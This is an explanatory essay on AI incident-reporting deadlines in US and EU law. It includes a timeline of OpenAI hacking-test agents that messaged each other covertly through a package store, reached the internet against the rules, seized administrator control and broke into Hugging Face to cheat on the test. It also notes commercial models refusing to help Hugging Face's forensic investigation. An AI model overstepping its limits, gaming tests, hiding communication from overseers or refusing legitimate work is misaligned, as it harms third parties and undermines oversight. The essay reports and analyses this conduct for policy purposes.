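# Detecting AI misalignment incidents in time for short reporting deadlines

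## The reporting deadlines and the steps between a failure and a report

An AI incident report is a notice that a company sends to a public authority after one of its AI models has contributed to serious harm or, under some laws, has deceived its developer. The duty to report is new for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union required these developers to report incidents. California, New York and Illinois have since added their own requirements. The United States still had no federal framework by June 2026, when the comparison in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) ends.

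The American and European rules give a developer between one and fifteen days to report. Fifteen days is plenty of time to report an obvious failure. But some failures of AI models are hard to see, and some look like ordinary mistakes even to the people who find them, so it matters a lot when the reporting period starts.

### What a misalignment incident is

A misalignment incident is an event in which an AI model acts against what its developer or user intended, without an outsider directing it to. Most relevant cases involve agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

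Misuse differs from misalignment because the model does what its user wants, but the user wants something harmful, such as help with a fraud. In a security breach, an outsider breaks into the developer's systems, perhaps to steal the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves), and the model may have done nothing.

A misalignment incident can be hard to tell from an ordinary bug. A bug is a fault in conventional software, such as a script that deletes the wrong folder every time it runs, whereas in a misalignment incident the model chooses the action. But a missing folder looks the same whether a script or an agent deleted it. If an agent did, it may have misread its instructions, or it may have understood them and deleted the folder anyway. Both fit the definition of a misalignment incident, though the second is far more worrying, and staff can only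 tell them apart by looking at how the agent came to delete the folder.

The label can also depend on which company is classifying the event. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes one such case. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were agents running on its own models, which had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation. The same event was an outside attack for Hugging Face and a misalignment incident for OpenAI.

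A reportable incident is an event that meets the definition in a given law or code, and many such events have nothing to do with misalignment. The rules group misalignment with other causes of harm. The findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, list both malicious uses and malfunctions as sources of catastrophic risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, sets a single five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, whether a model copies its own weights out of secure storage or a thief takes them. Many misalignment incidents don't meet the definition in any law or code.

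### Five steps from failure to report

Before a report can reach an authority, five things have to happen:

1. The event: the model starts to do something its developer or user did not intend. It may be over in a minute or go on for weeks.
2. The first signal: some sign of the failure reaches a person or an alerting system.
3. Recognition: someone understands what the signal means.
4. The decision that the event is reportable, which usually takes lawyers as well as engineers.
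5. Filing: the developer sends the report.

Detection latency is the time from the start of the failure to the first signal, and recognition lag is the time from that signal to someone understanding what it means. To shorten detection latency, a developer needs to watch more of what its models do. During recognition lag the developer already has the evidence, so shortening it takes people with the time and knowledge to interpret it.

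Developers get the first sign of a failure in their own systems mainly from reasoning traces, monitors and retrospective review. Many current models write out their working before they answer or act. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and it can show why an agent did something as well as what it did, provided the text reflects the computation that drove the behaviour. A monitor is a system, often another AI model, that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags suspicious cases for a person to review. Retrospective review is a search of stored logs for failures that nobody caught at the time, so it always finds them late.

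Retrospective review also works only if the logs still exist. The European code warns in a recital that the relevant information is often scattered and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of a serious incident, and concludes that companies must start keeping records before one happens. The first sign of an incident can also come from outside the company. Companies that sign the code agree to look through police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other businesses how to report problems to them.

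A warning sign does not always lead to action. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw signs of trouble in late May 2026, about seven weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, but let the evaluation continue.

Developers have considerable discretion in deciding whether an event is reportable. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies still decide how, when and what to report, while governments are demanding change. This year, for example, OpenAI filed an EU report about an incident involving its agents and a German wiki, although The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* found no demonstrated harm and no obvious reporting deadline for unintended behaviour without consequences. OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, known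 as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026), though the EU's AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Near misses, events that did no reportable harm but could foreseeably have led to it, are the hardest to classify. The European code asks for data on them only as background to a serious incident that the company is already reporting.

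To meet a short reporting deadline, a company must have noticed the failure and have some idea of what it was, but it does not have to explain the failure within a few days. California's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report later. The first report under the European code is fuller and covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, but the analysis of root causes can wait. While an incident is unresolved, the company must send updates at least every four weeks, and it must file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

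### How a late report can be on time

In an invented example set in 2027, a developer uses an agent internally to test the software that monitors its other models.

- 2 March: the agent begins to report tests as passed when it has not run them.
- 20 April: a monitor flags one session. An analyst takes it for a slip and closes the alert.
- 15 June: an engineer who is searching old logs finds the same pattern in dozens of sessions, reads the reasoning traces and realises that the agent knew it had skipped the tests.
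- 18 June: safety staff and lawyers agree that this meets California's definition of a critical safety incident.
- 29 June: the developer files its report.

Detection latency here is 49 days and recognition lag is 56. California law allows 15 days from discovery to file a report. If discovery means the point when the engineer understood the failure, the developer met the deadline by filing 14 days later. The authority hears about the failure 119 days after it began.

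A much shorter deadline would have helped only a little. If the report had been due 72 hours after the engineer's discovery, the deadline would have been 18 June, day 108 of the failure, while the 15-day rule allows until day 120. Cutting the legal deadline by four fifths shortens the longest permissible delay by only a tenth, because both deadlines start after the 105 days it took for anyone to understand the failure.

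Of course, I could be accused of choosing the numbers to suit the point, and other numbers give the opposite result.

If a monitor flags a failure within minutes and an analyst understands it the same day, the time allowed for reporting makes up nearly the whole delay, so it matters a great deal whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days.

Whether the alert of 20 April started the clock is also open to argument. In New York and Illinois, the clock can start once a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A regulator might say that the flagged session contained those facts, so the report was due on 23 April and came more than two months late. The developer would answer that one odd session is not enough to support that belief.

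All the deadlines in the table below start from some form of knowledge of the incident, and none of the rules limits the time between the failure and the first signal. The rules still put some indirect pressure on the earlier steps. For example, California law requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and a company that breaks its own framework can be fined.

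### The deadlines as of December 2026

The three American laws share most of their definitions. They apply to frontier developers, meaning those who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very large training runs use. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) puts the EU's threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations for a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver.

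| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers whose models they develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger, as in California | Starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, once in force |
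| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger, as in California | Starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, once in force |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | From awareness of the model's involvement: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Operating since August 2025 | No, but a binding duty to report "without undue delay" lies behind it |
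| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | From awareness: 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | High-risk rules start 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |

California's law is therefore the only one of the three state laws that binds anyone today. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives 1 January 2026 as the start date for the law's reporting duties. The 24-hour notice goes to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police, while ordinary reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

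New York's 72-hour deadline comes from the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A developer that has already warned the police within 24 hours must still report to that office within 72, as Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California uses the same revenue threshold and caps fines at $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report but do not face these fines.

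The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027. The reasonable-belief trigger in the table comes from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final enactment. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* confirms that the signed law has the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines.

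The European code is voluntary, but it spells out a legal obligation. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The code sets deadlines in days for these reports, with an exception for "exceptional circumstances". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta has not, and must show the Commission that it meets its obligations some other way. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November 2026.

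Article 73 is a separate duty, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains. It covers AI systems in sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring or running a power grid. A provider may file an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. Before it has informed the authorities, the provider must not change the system in a way that could spoil a later investigation. Under the Commission's draft guidance, such changes include modifying log files. Reports generally go to national authorities, but after this year's amendments the AI Office will receive some of those about systems that a provider has built on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

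Article 73's reporting duty seems to be delayed until the rules on high-risk systems apply, which is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which regulate high-risk systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 73 is outside those sections, so one could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that make a system "high-risk", so until they apply, the article covers little or nothing. Pinsent Masons, writing before the amendments were formally adopted, also counted incident reporting among the delayed duties.

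## Three views on short deadlines

New York and California define a reportable incident in the same way, but New York will allow 72 hours for a report and California allows 15 days. The difference reflects a disagreement about what delays reports. Supporters of short deadlines think companies withhold what they know for too long. The developers' industry body thinks companies need the time because hurried reports are unreliable. A third group, mostly researchers, worries more about the time before anyone at the company notices an incident, when the reporting deadline has not started to run.

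### The case for short deadlines

When an agent goes wrong, it is often in someone else's system. The owner of that system can change passwords, check records or discard a false entry, but only after hearing that something has happened. These steps don't require knowing why the agent did it, so the developer's investigation may take weeks without changing what the owner should do on the first day.

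When one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month after discovering the breach before it told the government. According to Fischer and Presta, it later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first.

The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, present its short deadline as one of its advantages over California's law. Their announcement of the signing, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists reports within 72 hours, "as opposed to 15 days", among the extra protections. It also highlights the rule that a developer must report whenever it reasonably believes an incident has occurred. If the deadline ran only from a formal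 finding, a company's lawyers could postpone the report by postponing the finding.

Supporters can also point out that the report requires little information. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists New York's four required items, which match California's. A developer that knows it has had an incident already knows most of this information.

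Gounardes and Bores had heard repeatedly that the leading developers couldn't comply with a law like their RAISE Act. In August 2025, after Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others had signed the EU's code of practice, the two replied in the New York State Senate's *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025) that this claim "was always a lie". The signatures show that large developers will accept deadlines counted in days. They are weaker evidence that developers will accept New York's 72 hours, because the code sets a shorter deadline only for disruption of critical infrastructure.

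Proposed federal deadlines have become shorter. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report incidents, down from 15 days in a discussion draft seven weeks earlier. It would also override the state reporting rules.

The White House has asked for even faster reporting. In October, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's new task force on advanced AI, warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) summarizes the demand as requiring developers to disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the demand to an Anthropic test model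 that had submitted visa applications to the State Department.

So far, no rule backs the demand. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, according to Stan, though it put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system for companies to give the government early warnings. In September, AI chief executives signed an accord with the White House that Trump called "morally binding".

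The argument from third parties is strong, but it supports a slightly different duty from the one in the statutes. If the point of a short deadline is to let victims act, the law should require developers to tell them. Under New York's law, the report goes to a state office, which may pass it on to other government bodies. A private company whose systems an agent has damaged would still depend on the developer, or on luck, to hear about it.

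### The case for narrow duties and time to investigate

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), it accepts that governments need reports of serious incidents but is concerned about what happens when the duty to report is loosely defined.

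A regulator's staff can act on only so many reports. The Forum argues that if the definition of an incident is too broad, the reports that call for action will be hard to find among the rest. Companies will also interpret a vague definition differently, so nobody will be able to compare their reports. The Forum therefore wants definitions tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, and a say in drafting them for the companies that must report.

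The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary channels. Companies share early warnings with each other and with governments because they trust that doing so won't harm them. If sharing a warning could trigger a legal duty to report, the Forum expects companies to "rationally limit what they share", so a broad duty might reduce what everyone knows. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. An agent that departs from its instructions doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, although "model autonomy" appears as an example of a capability of concern. The Forum credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements at member firms, though it doesn't name them.

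The Forum asks for deadlines that "allow for thorough analysis". It argues that if deadlines are set as though a company has already found the root cause or measured the full impact, they will produce unreliable reports or place unrealistic burdens on the people writing them. The brief includes no figures on how often early reports are wrong, and it doesn't propose a number of days.

The American state laws don't require a root cause, so the objection doesn't seem to apply to them. But New York's short list of requirements includes the reasons the incident qualifies, which can be hard to establish. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that an event that has harmed nobody yet is reportable only if it falls under the clause on a model deceiving its developer. Deciding whether a model deceived anyone can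 take a real investigation.

Arnold and Llerena try the exercise on the Hugging Face breach. They can't tell from the public record whether OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing. They think it could be argued that the evaluation was not designed to elicit deception. They find it hardest to show that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company with better information would still have to make all these judgements before it knew whether a report was due.

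The Forum would address this difficulty by allowing more time. Arnold and Llerena would lower the threshold, because they think the purpose of a report is to produce this kind of information, so it makes no sense to demand it before anyone sends a report. I find their answer more convincing for short first notices, which are easy to write and correct, than for detailed reports.

The concern about legal exposure is harder to answer. A candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would value that record as much as a safety researcher. New York's law offers some protection, since it exempts the reports from public disclosure and gives private parties no right to sue under it. But the office that receives a report may share it with other government bodies, and the attorney general can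 seek penalties for false statements as well as for failures to report. If a company has three days to describe a confusing event, its lawyer will probably advise saying as little as possible.

The warning about a flood of reports doesn't fit the present, because Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definitions. A regulator relying on mandatory state reports would therefore have learned of hardly any of this year's best-known incidents. The Forum could reply that a precise definition should work this way, with voluntary sharing to cover the rest. But voluntary disclosure can be slow. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked for comment. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails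 for growth* (2026) lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, and warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee disclosure.

### What New York traded

The RAISE Act's final text shows that the arguments for a short deadline carried weight with legislators. Its sponsors say that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out the original text and proposed language almost identical to California's. She did not, however, copy California's 15-day deadline.

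The final version, after amendments in 2026, follows California on most points. According to Morrison Foerster, the heavier duties now apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas the earlier text used a measure of computing power. The maximum fines are a tenth of what they were: $1 million instead of $10 million for a first violation, and $3 million instead of $30 million after that. Enforcement was moved to January 2027. The final version keeps the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief trigger.

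The sponsors got the short deadline they wanted, but the law moved towards the industry's position on scope and penalties. I doubt that the deadline is very useful by itself, because so few events currently trigger it. That could change in New York without a new statute. FPF's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts New York's office, which can make rules directly, with California, which relies on recommendations to its legislature to update the definitions. The New York office may add its own reporting requirements, which is presumably what worries companies that want the scope fixed in advance.

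A compromise on deadline length is possible. Arnold and Llerena would reserve rapid reports for a small group of severe incidents that need a response from the police or other authorities. They think reports on many other events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, can wait longer so that staff can concentrate on containing the problem. If a rapid report would interfere with that work, the company would send a simple notice first and a fuller account once the incident is over or when officials ask. They would also accept reports that companies anonymise and combine. Because each report would take less work, the rules could cover a much wider range of events than they do today.

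### The case that noticing is the slow step

One of this year's smaller incidents shows why some researchers care less about the deadline. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. The police complained that detecting and reporting it took roughly two months. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a 72-hour rule could have shortened only the time between detection and notification.

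Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face became public, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Some had presumably gone unnoticed in the logs until someone had a reason to look.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, offers the fullest set of remedies. Kara begins by observing that the public learned of recent incidents through independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached and voluntary statements by developers, not through mandatory reporting. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet their threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the European rules require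 neither an independent external investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

The brief makes seven recommendations, and none concerns the number of days a company has to report. In two of them, Kara proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal evaluation, and developers often use their most capable models internally before anyone else sees them.

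Two other recommendations concern finding out what happened. Governments would specify which data developers must preserve, because a retrospective review may otherwise have nothing to search. They would also require more reliable attribution, so that people can tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face disclosed its breach five days before OpenAI said publicly that its own models were responsible. A victim who can identify an agent's developer at once can be the first to alert the developer, which matters most when the developer's own monitors have missed the failure.

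Kara would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, someone would check the fixes, and other companies would hear the lessons. Governments outside the United States and the EU have taken an interest in sharing such lessons. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international reporting pilot at a leaders' meeting on 28 October so that lessons would reach beyond one company or country, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

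GovAI also recommends piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. Both GovAI and the Forum worry about legal exposure. The Forum would therefore keep near misses out of mandatory reporting, whereas GovAI would include them and reduce the legal penalties for reporting them honestly.

These measures would greatly improve the quality of reports. I am less sure how much they would shorten the time it takes to detect incidents, because they include no separate duty to monitor agents, and a company can't report a near miss it never noticed. They would most plausibly speed up detection indirectly. If one developer's report prompts the others to search their logs, as seems to have happened this summer, then more reports lead to earlier discoveries elsewhere. But this works better when the first report arrives quickly, which is also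 an argument for short deadlines.

Federal agencies have gone further on records. In October three of them, including the standards agency NIST and the National Security Agency, issued voluntary guidance on incidents that happen while companies train and evaluate advanced agents. According to Hoefer, the guidance covers tamper-resistant logs, reconstruction of what the agents did, root-cause analysis and stronger controls before a system resumes work. The agencies also set up channels for companies to share near misses. These measures address the part of the timeline that the state deadlines don't cover.

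*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's SB 53, approaches the problem from the government's side. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may entrench bad rules if it regulates too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if it waits. The report regards SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because the law makes companies produce evidence about risks, including incident reports, and gives public bodies the means to check it. It calls on California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to build up the organisations that can evaluate companies' claims.

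It also treats triage, or sorting incoming incident information by importance, as one of the choices that California must make early and will live with for years. Triage offers another answer to the Forum's fear of too many reports. A government can narrow what companies send, or it can accept more and get better at sorting it, which takes staff and expertise. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

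Several researchers look to aviation for ways to encourage candid reporting. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* attributes the success of the American Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than a million reports, to three features. NASA holds the data instead of the aviation regulator, people who report receive immunity from enforcement, and staff anonymise reports before they enter the database. The article criticises SAFE, a proposal backed by more than 120 organisations, for adopting aviation's reporting duties without its protections. SAFE combines tight deadlines with requirements to provide detailed evidence and notify affected parties.

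The law can require reporting and still protect those who report. EU aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment of the person who reports, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the AI Act. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes liability protection or regulatory "good faith" credits for firms that disclose near misses. By November, the White House task force had also moved in this direction and was urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the news page of the software company Emergent.

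The comparison with aviation is imperfect, however, because a pilot who reports a mistake is usually an employee who could lose a licence. In AI the duty to report falls on the company, which decides how much to spend on monitoring and how fast to release a model. Immunity is easy to defend for an engineer who speaks up, but giving it to the company could excuse the decisions that made the incident likely. A safe harbour would have to cover reporting but not the causes of the failure, and the two may be hard to separate in practice.

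### The four questions that divide them

If developers usually notice failures within hours, supporters of short deadlines are right to focus on the days between noticing a failure and reporting it. But if developers usually take months to notice, spending money on monitoring would do more good than shortening the deadline.

Developers may be unable to detect quiet failures such as deception, goal drift and subtle sabotage. These may cause no obvious damage and, unlike a breach of another company's systems, may leave no victim to complain. If monitors and log searches can't find them, developers won't report them whatever the deadline, and GovAI's preserved data will help only if someone can later recognise what it contains.

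How hard a short deadline is to meet depends on what developers must report and when the deadline starts running. Today's narrow definitions keep the number of reports small, which makes a 72-hour deadline easier to meet. If a legislature added near misses without extending the deadline, the Frontier Model Forum's objections about volume and hurried analysis would become much more serious. A company and its regulator may also disagree about when reasonable belief began, and therefore about when the 72 hours started.

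Short deadlines may distort what companies report. A company with three days to decide may report the failures that are easy to classify and explain the rest away as errors. It may also look less hard for failures, since it can't miss a deadline for one it never finds. Arnold and Llerena see the same incentive in risk assessments: if companies must report only when they carry out an assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard, they gain by skipping assessments or doing them badly.

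## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident from first sign to disclosure

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best documented misalignment incident so far, so it is a good case for checking whether a developer was slow to notice the failure or to understand it. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they began exchanging messages, got online and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems in an attempt to cheat on the test.

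Most of the dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. Hugging Face has published its own accounts, and three outside researchers studied the agents' behaviour around the time of the breach.

### What OpenAI saw before the breach

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file that was missing from its task. It left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. The next day, other agents came across such notes and began adding their own, using the store as a message board.

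Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet against OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's report doesn't describe what the team did about it.

A month later, on 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity in the research systems. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the alert among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

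The agents carried on, and late on 4 July their activity knocked the package store out of service. Responders who investigated on 5 July found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The agents had done so on 26 June, nine days earlier. This time OpenAI took the store offline the same day. It also revoked the agents' credentials, brought up a rebuilt version of the store and told the software's maker about the flaw. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

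Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. OpenAI had repaired the software without addressing why the agents kept attacking it. Its responders had identified the message board eight days before the repair, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the board or see why the agents' communication mattered.

| Date in 2026 | Signal or event | What OpenAI made of it | Days before OpenAI made the link |
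|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents | Nobody noticed | 69 |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees the messages and the forbidden internet access | No known response | 55 |
| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual network activity | Responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff let the test continue | 23 |
| 5 July | The package store fails and monitoring raises an alert | Responders treated it as a security breach, and tests resumed two days later | 15 |
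| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | No alert | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by unknown agents | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was safe | 4 |
| 19 July | A security tool flags odd activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders traced it to the test and began stopping the runs | 1 |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare stolen credentials | OpenAI linked its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face | 0 |
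| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | | |

### How the two companies found that they had the same incident

Hugging Face noticed the attack long before OpenAI did. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems early on Saturday 11 July. They last acted on the afternoon of Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut their network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The intrusion lasted four and a half days, counting the agents' preparations from 9 July, and continued for about 58 hours after they first extracted data.

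Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system, which sorts through the company's security data, with connecting several signals into one alarm. But Hugging Face also had trouble recognising the attack. It published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's summary of that account, several of the company's security tools reacted during the attack, but their alerts stayed at too low a severity and nobody put them together in time. The weekend may have made this worse. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

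To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. When it disclosed the incident on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had powered the attack.

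OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a worried customer. The disclosure had described an autonomous system, apparently built on tools for security research, that operated through many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). OpenAI had spent part of that month cleaning up after agents on a security test. The resemblance seems obvious in hindsight, but many other groups could have been running similar tools, and the leaders who might have made the connection had only some of the information.

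OpenAI's response started with an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. The alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure and was unrelated to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert.

The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while cleaning up after its own breach. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account that the agents had used for storage. This exchange is Willison's favourite detail of the affair (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). Each company had evidence that the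 other needed, and they put it together through a fairly routine request about credentials.

### Where the time went

It took OpenAI 69 days from the agents' first message to discover that they had attacked another company. The first 14 days were detection latency, when no person had seen anything. The remaining 55 days, about four fifths of the delay, were recognition lag. They began when a team inside OpenAI saw agents messaging one another and getting online, the two behaviours that later made the breach possible.

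If the count starts with the July break-in, which is arguably a different failure from the stray note in May, the proportions reverse. A little over eight days passed between the first exposure of Hugging Face's data and the alert of 19 July, and OpenAI then made the link in about a day. The alert was partly luck, because OpenAI's monitoring never detected the attack on Hugging Face itself. OpenAI might have stayed unaware for longer if the agents had left its own systems alone that Sunday.

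Sensing also failed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and did not alert the researchers running the evaluation. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed reasoning traces from the training of the model most involved. It found that the model had increasingly probed off-limits parts of its environment, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply. In some cases, the training had rewarded this behaviour. Nobody had noticed the trend during training.

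But recognition was the bigger failure, because OpenAI could have prevented the breach by better recognizing the signals it already had. By 5 July, six days before the agents reached Hugging Face's data, staff had seen them exchange messages, reach the internet and take control of an internal service. Another sensor would have added little to the case for keeping the tests switched off. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

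Why staff didn't make more of the early signs is less clear, but the test itself is probably part of the explanation. An agent that is supposed to hack something will produce alerts that look like hacking, and an on-call engineer who traces one to a hacking test may think the test explains it. OpenAI also says that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take several specialist teams. That fits the response in early July, when security staff found a compromised service and handled it as a security problem. An alignment researcher might have asked why the agents sought control of it.

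Pressure to release models may have contributed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* investigation based on internal messages and unnamed employees. Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives with concerns about poor monitoring of new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees were warning about a general weakness and had not detected this incident, but an organisation under such pressure has a reason to favour a harmless explanation for an alert.

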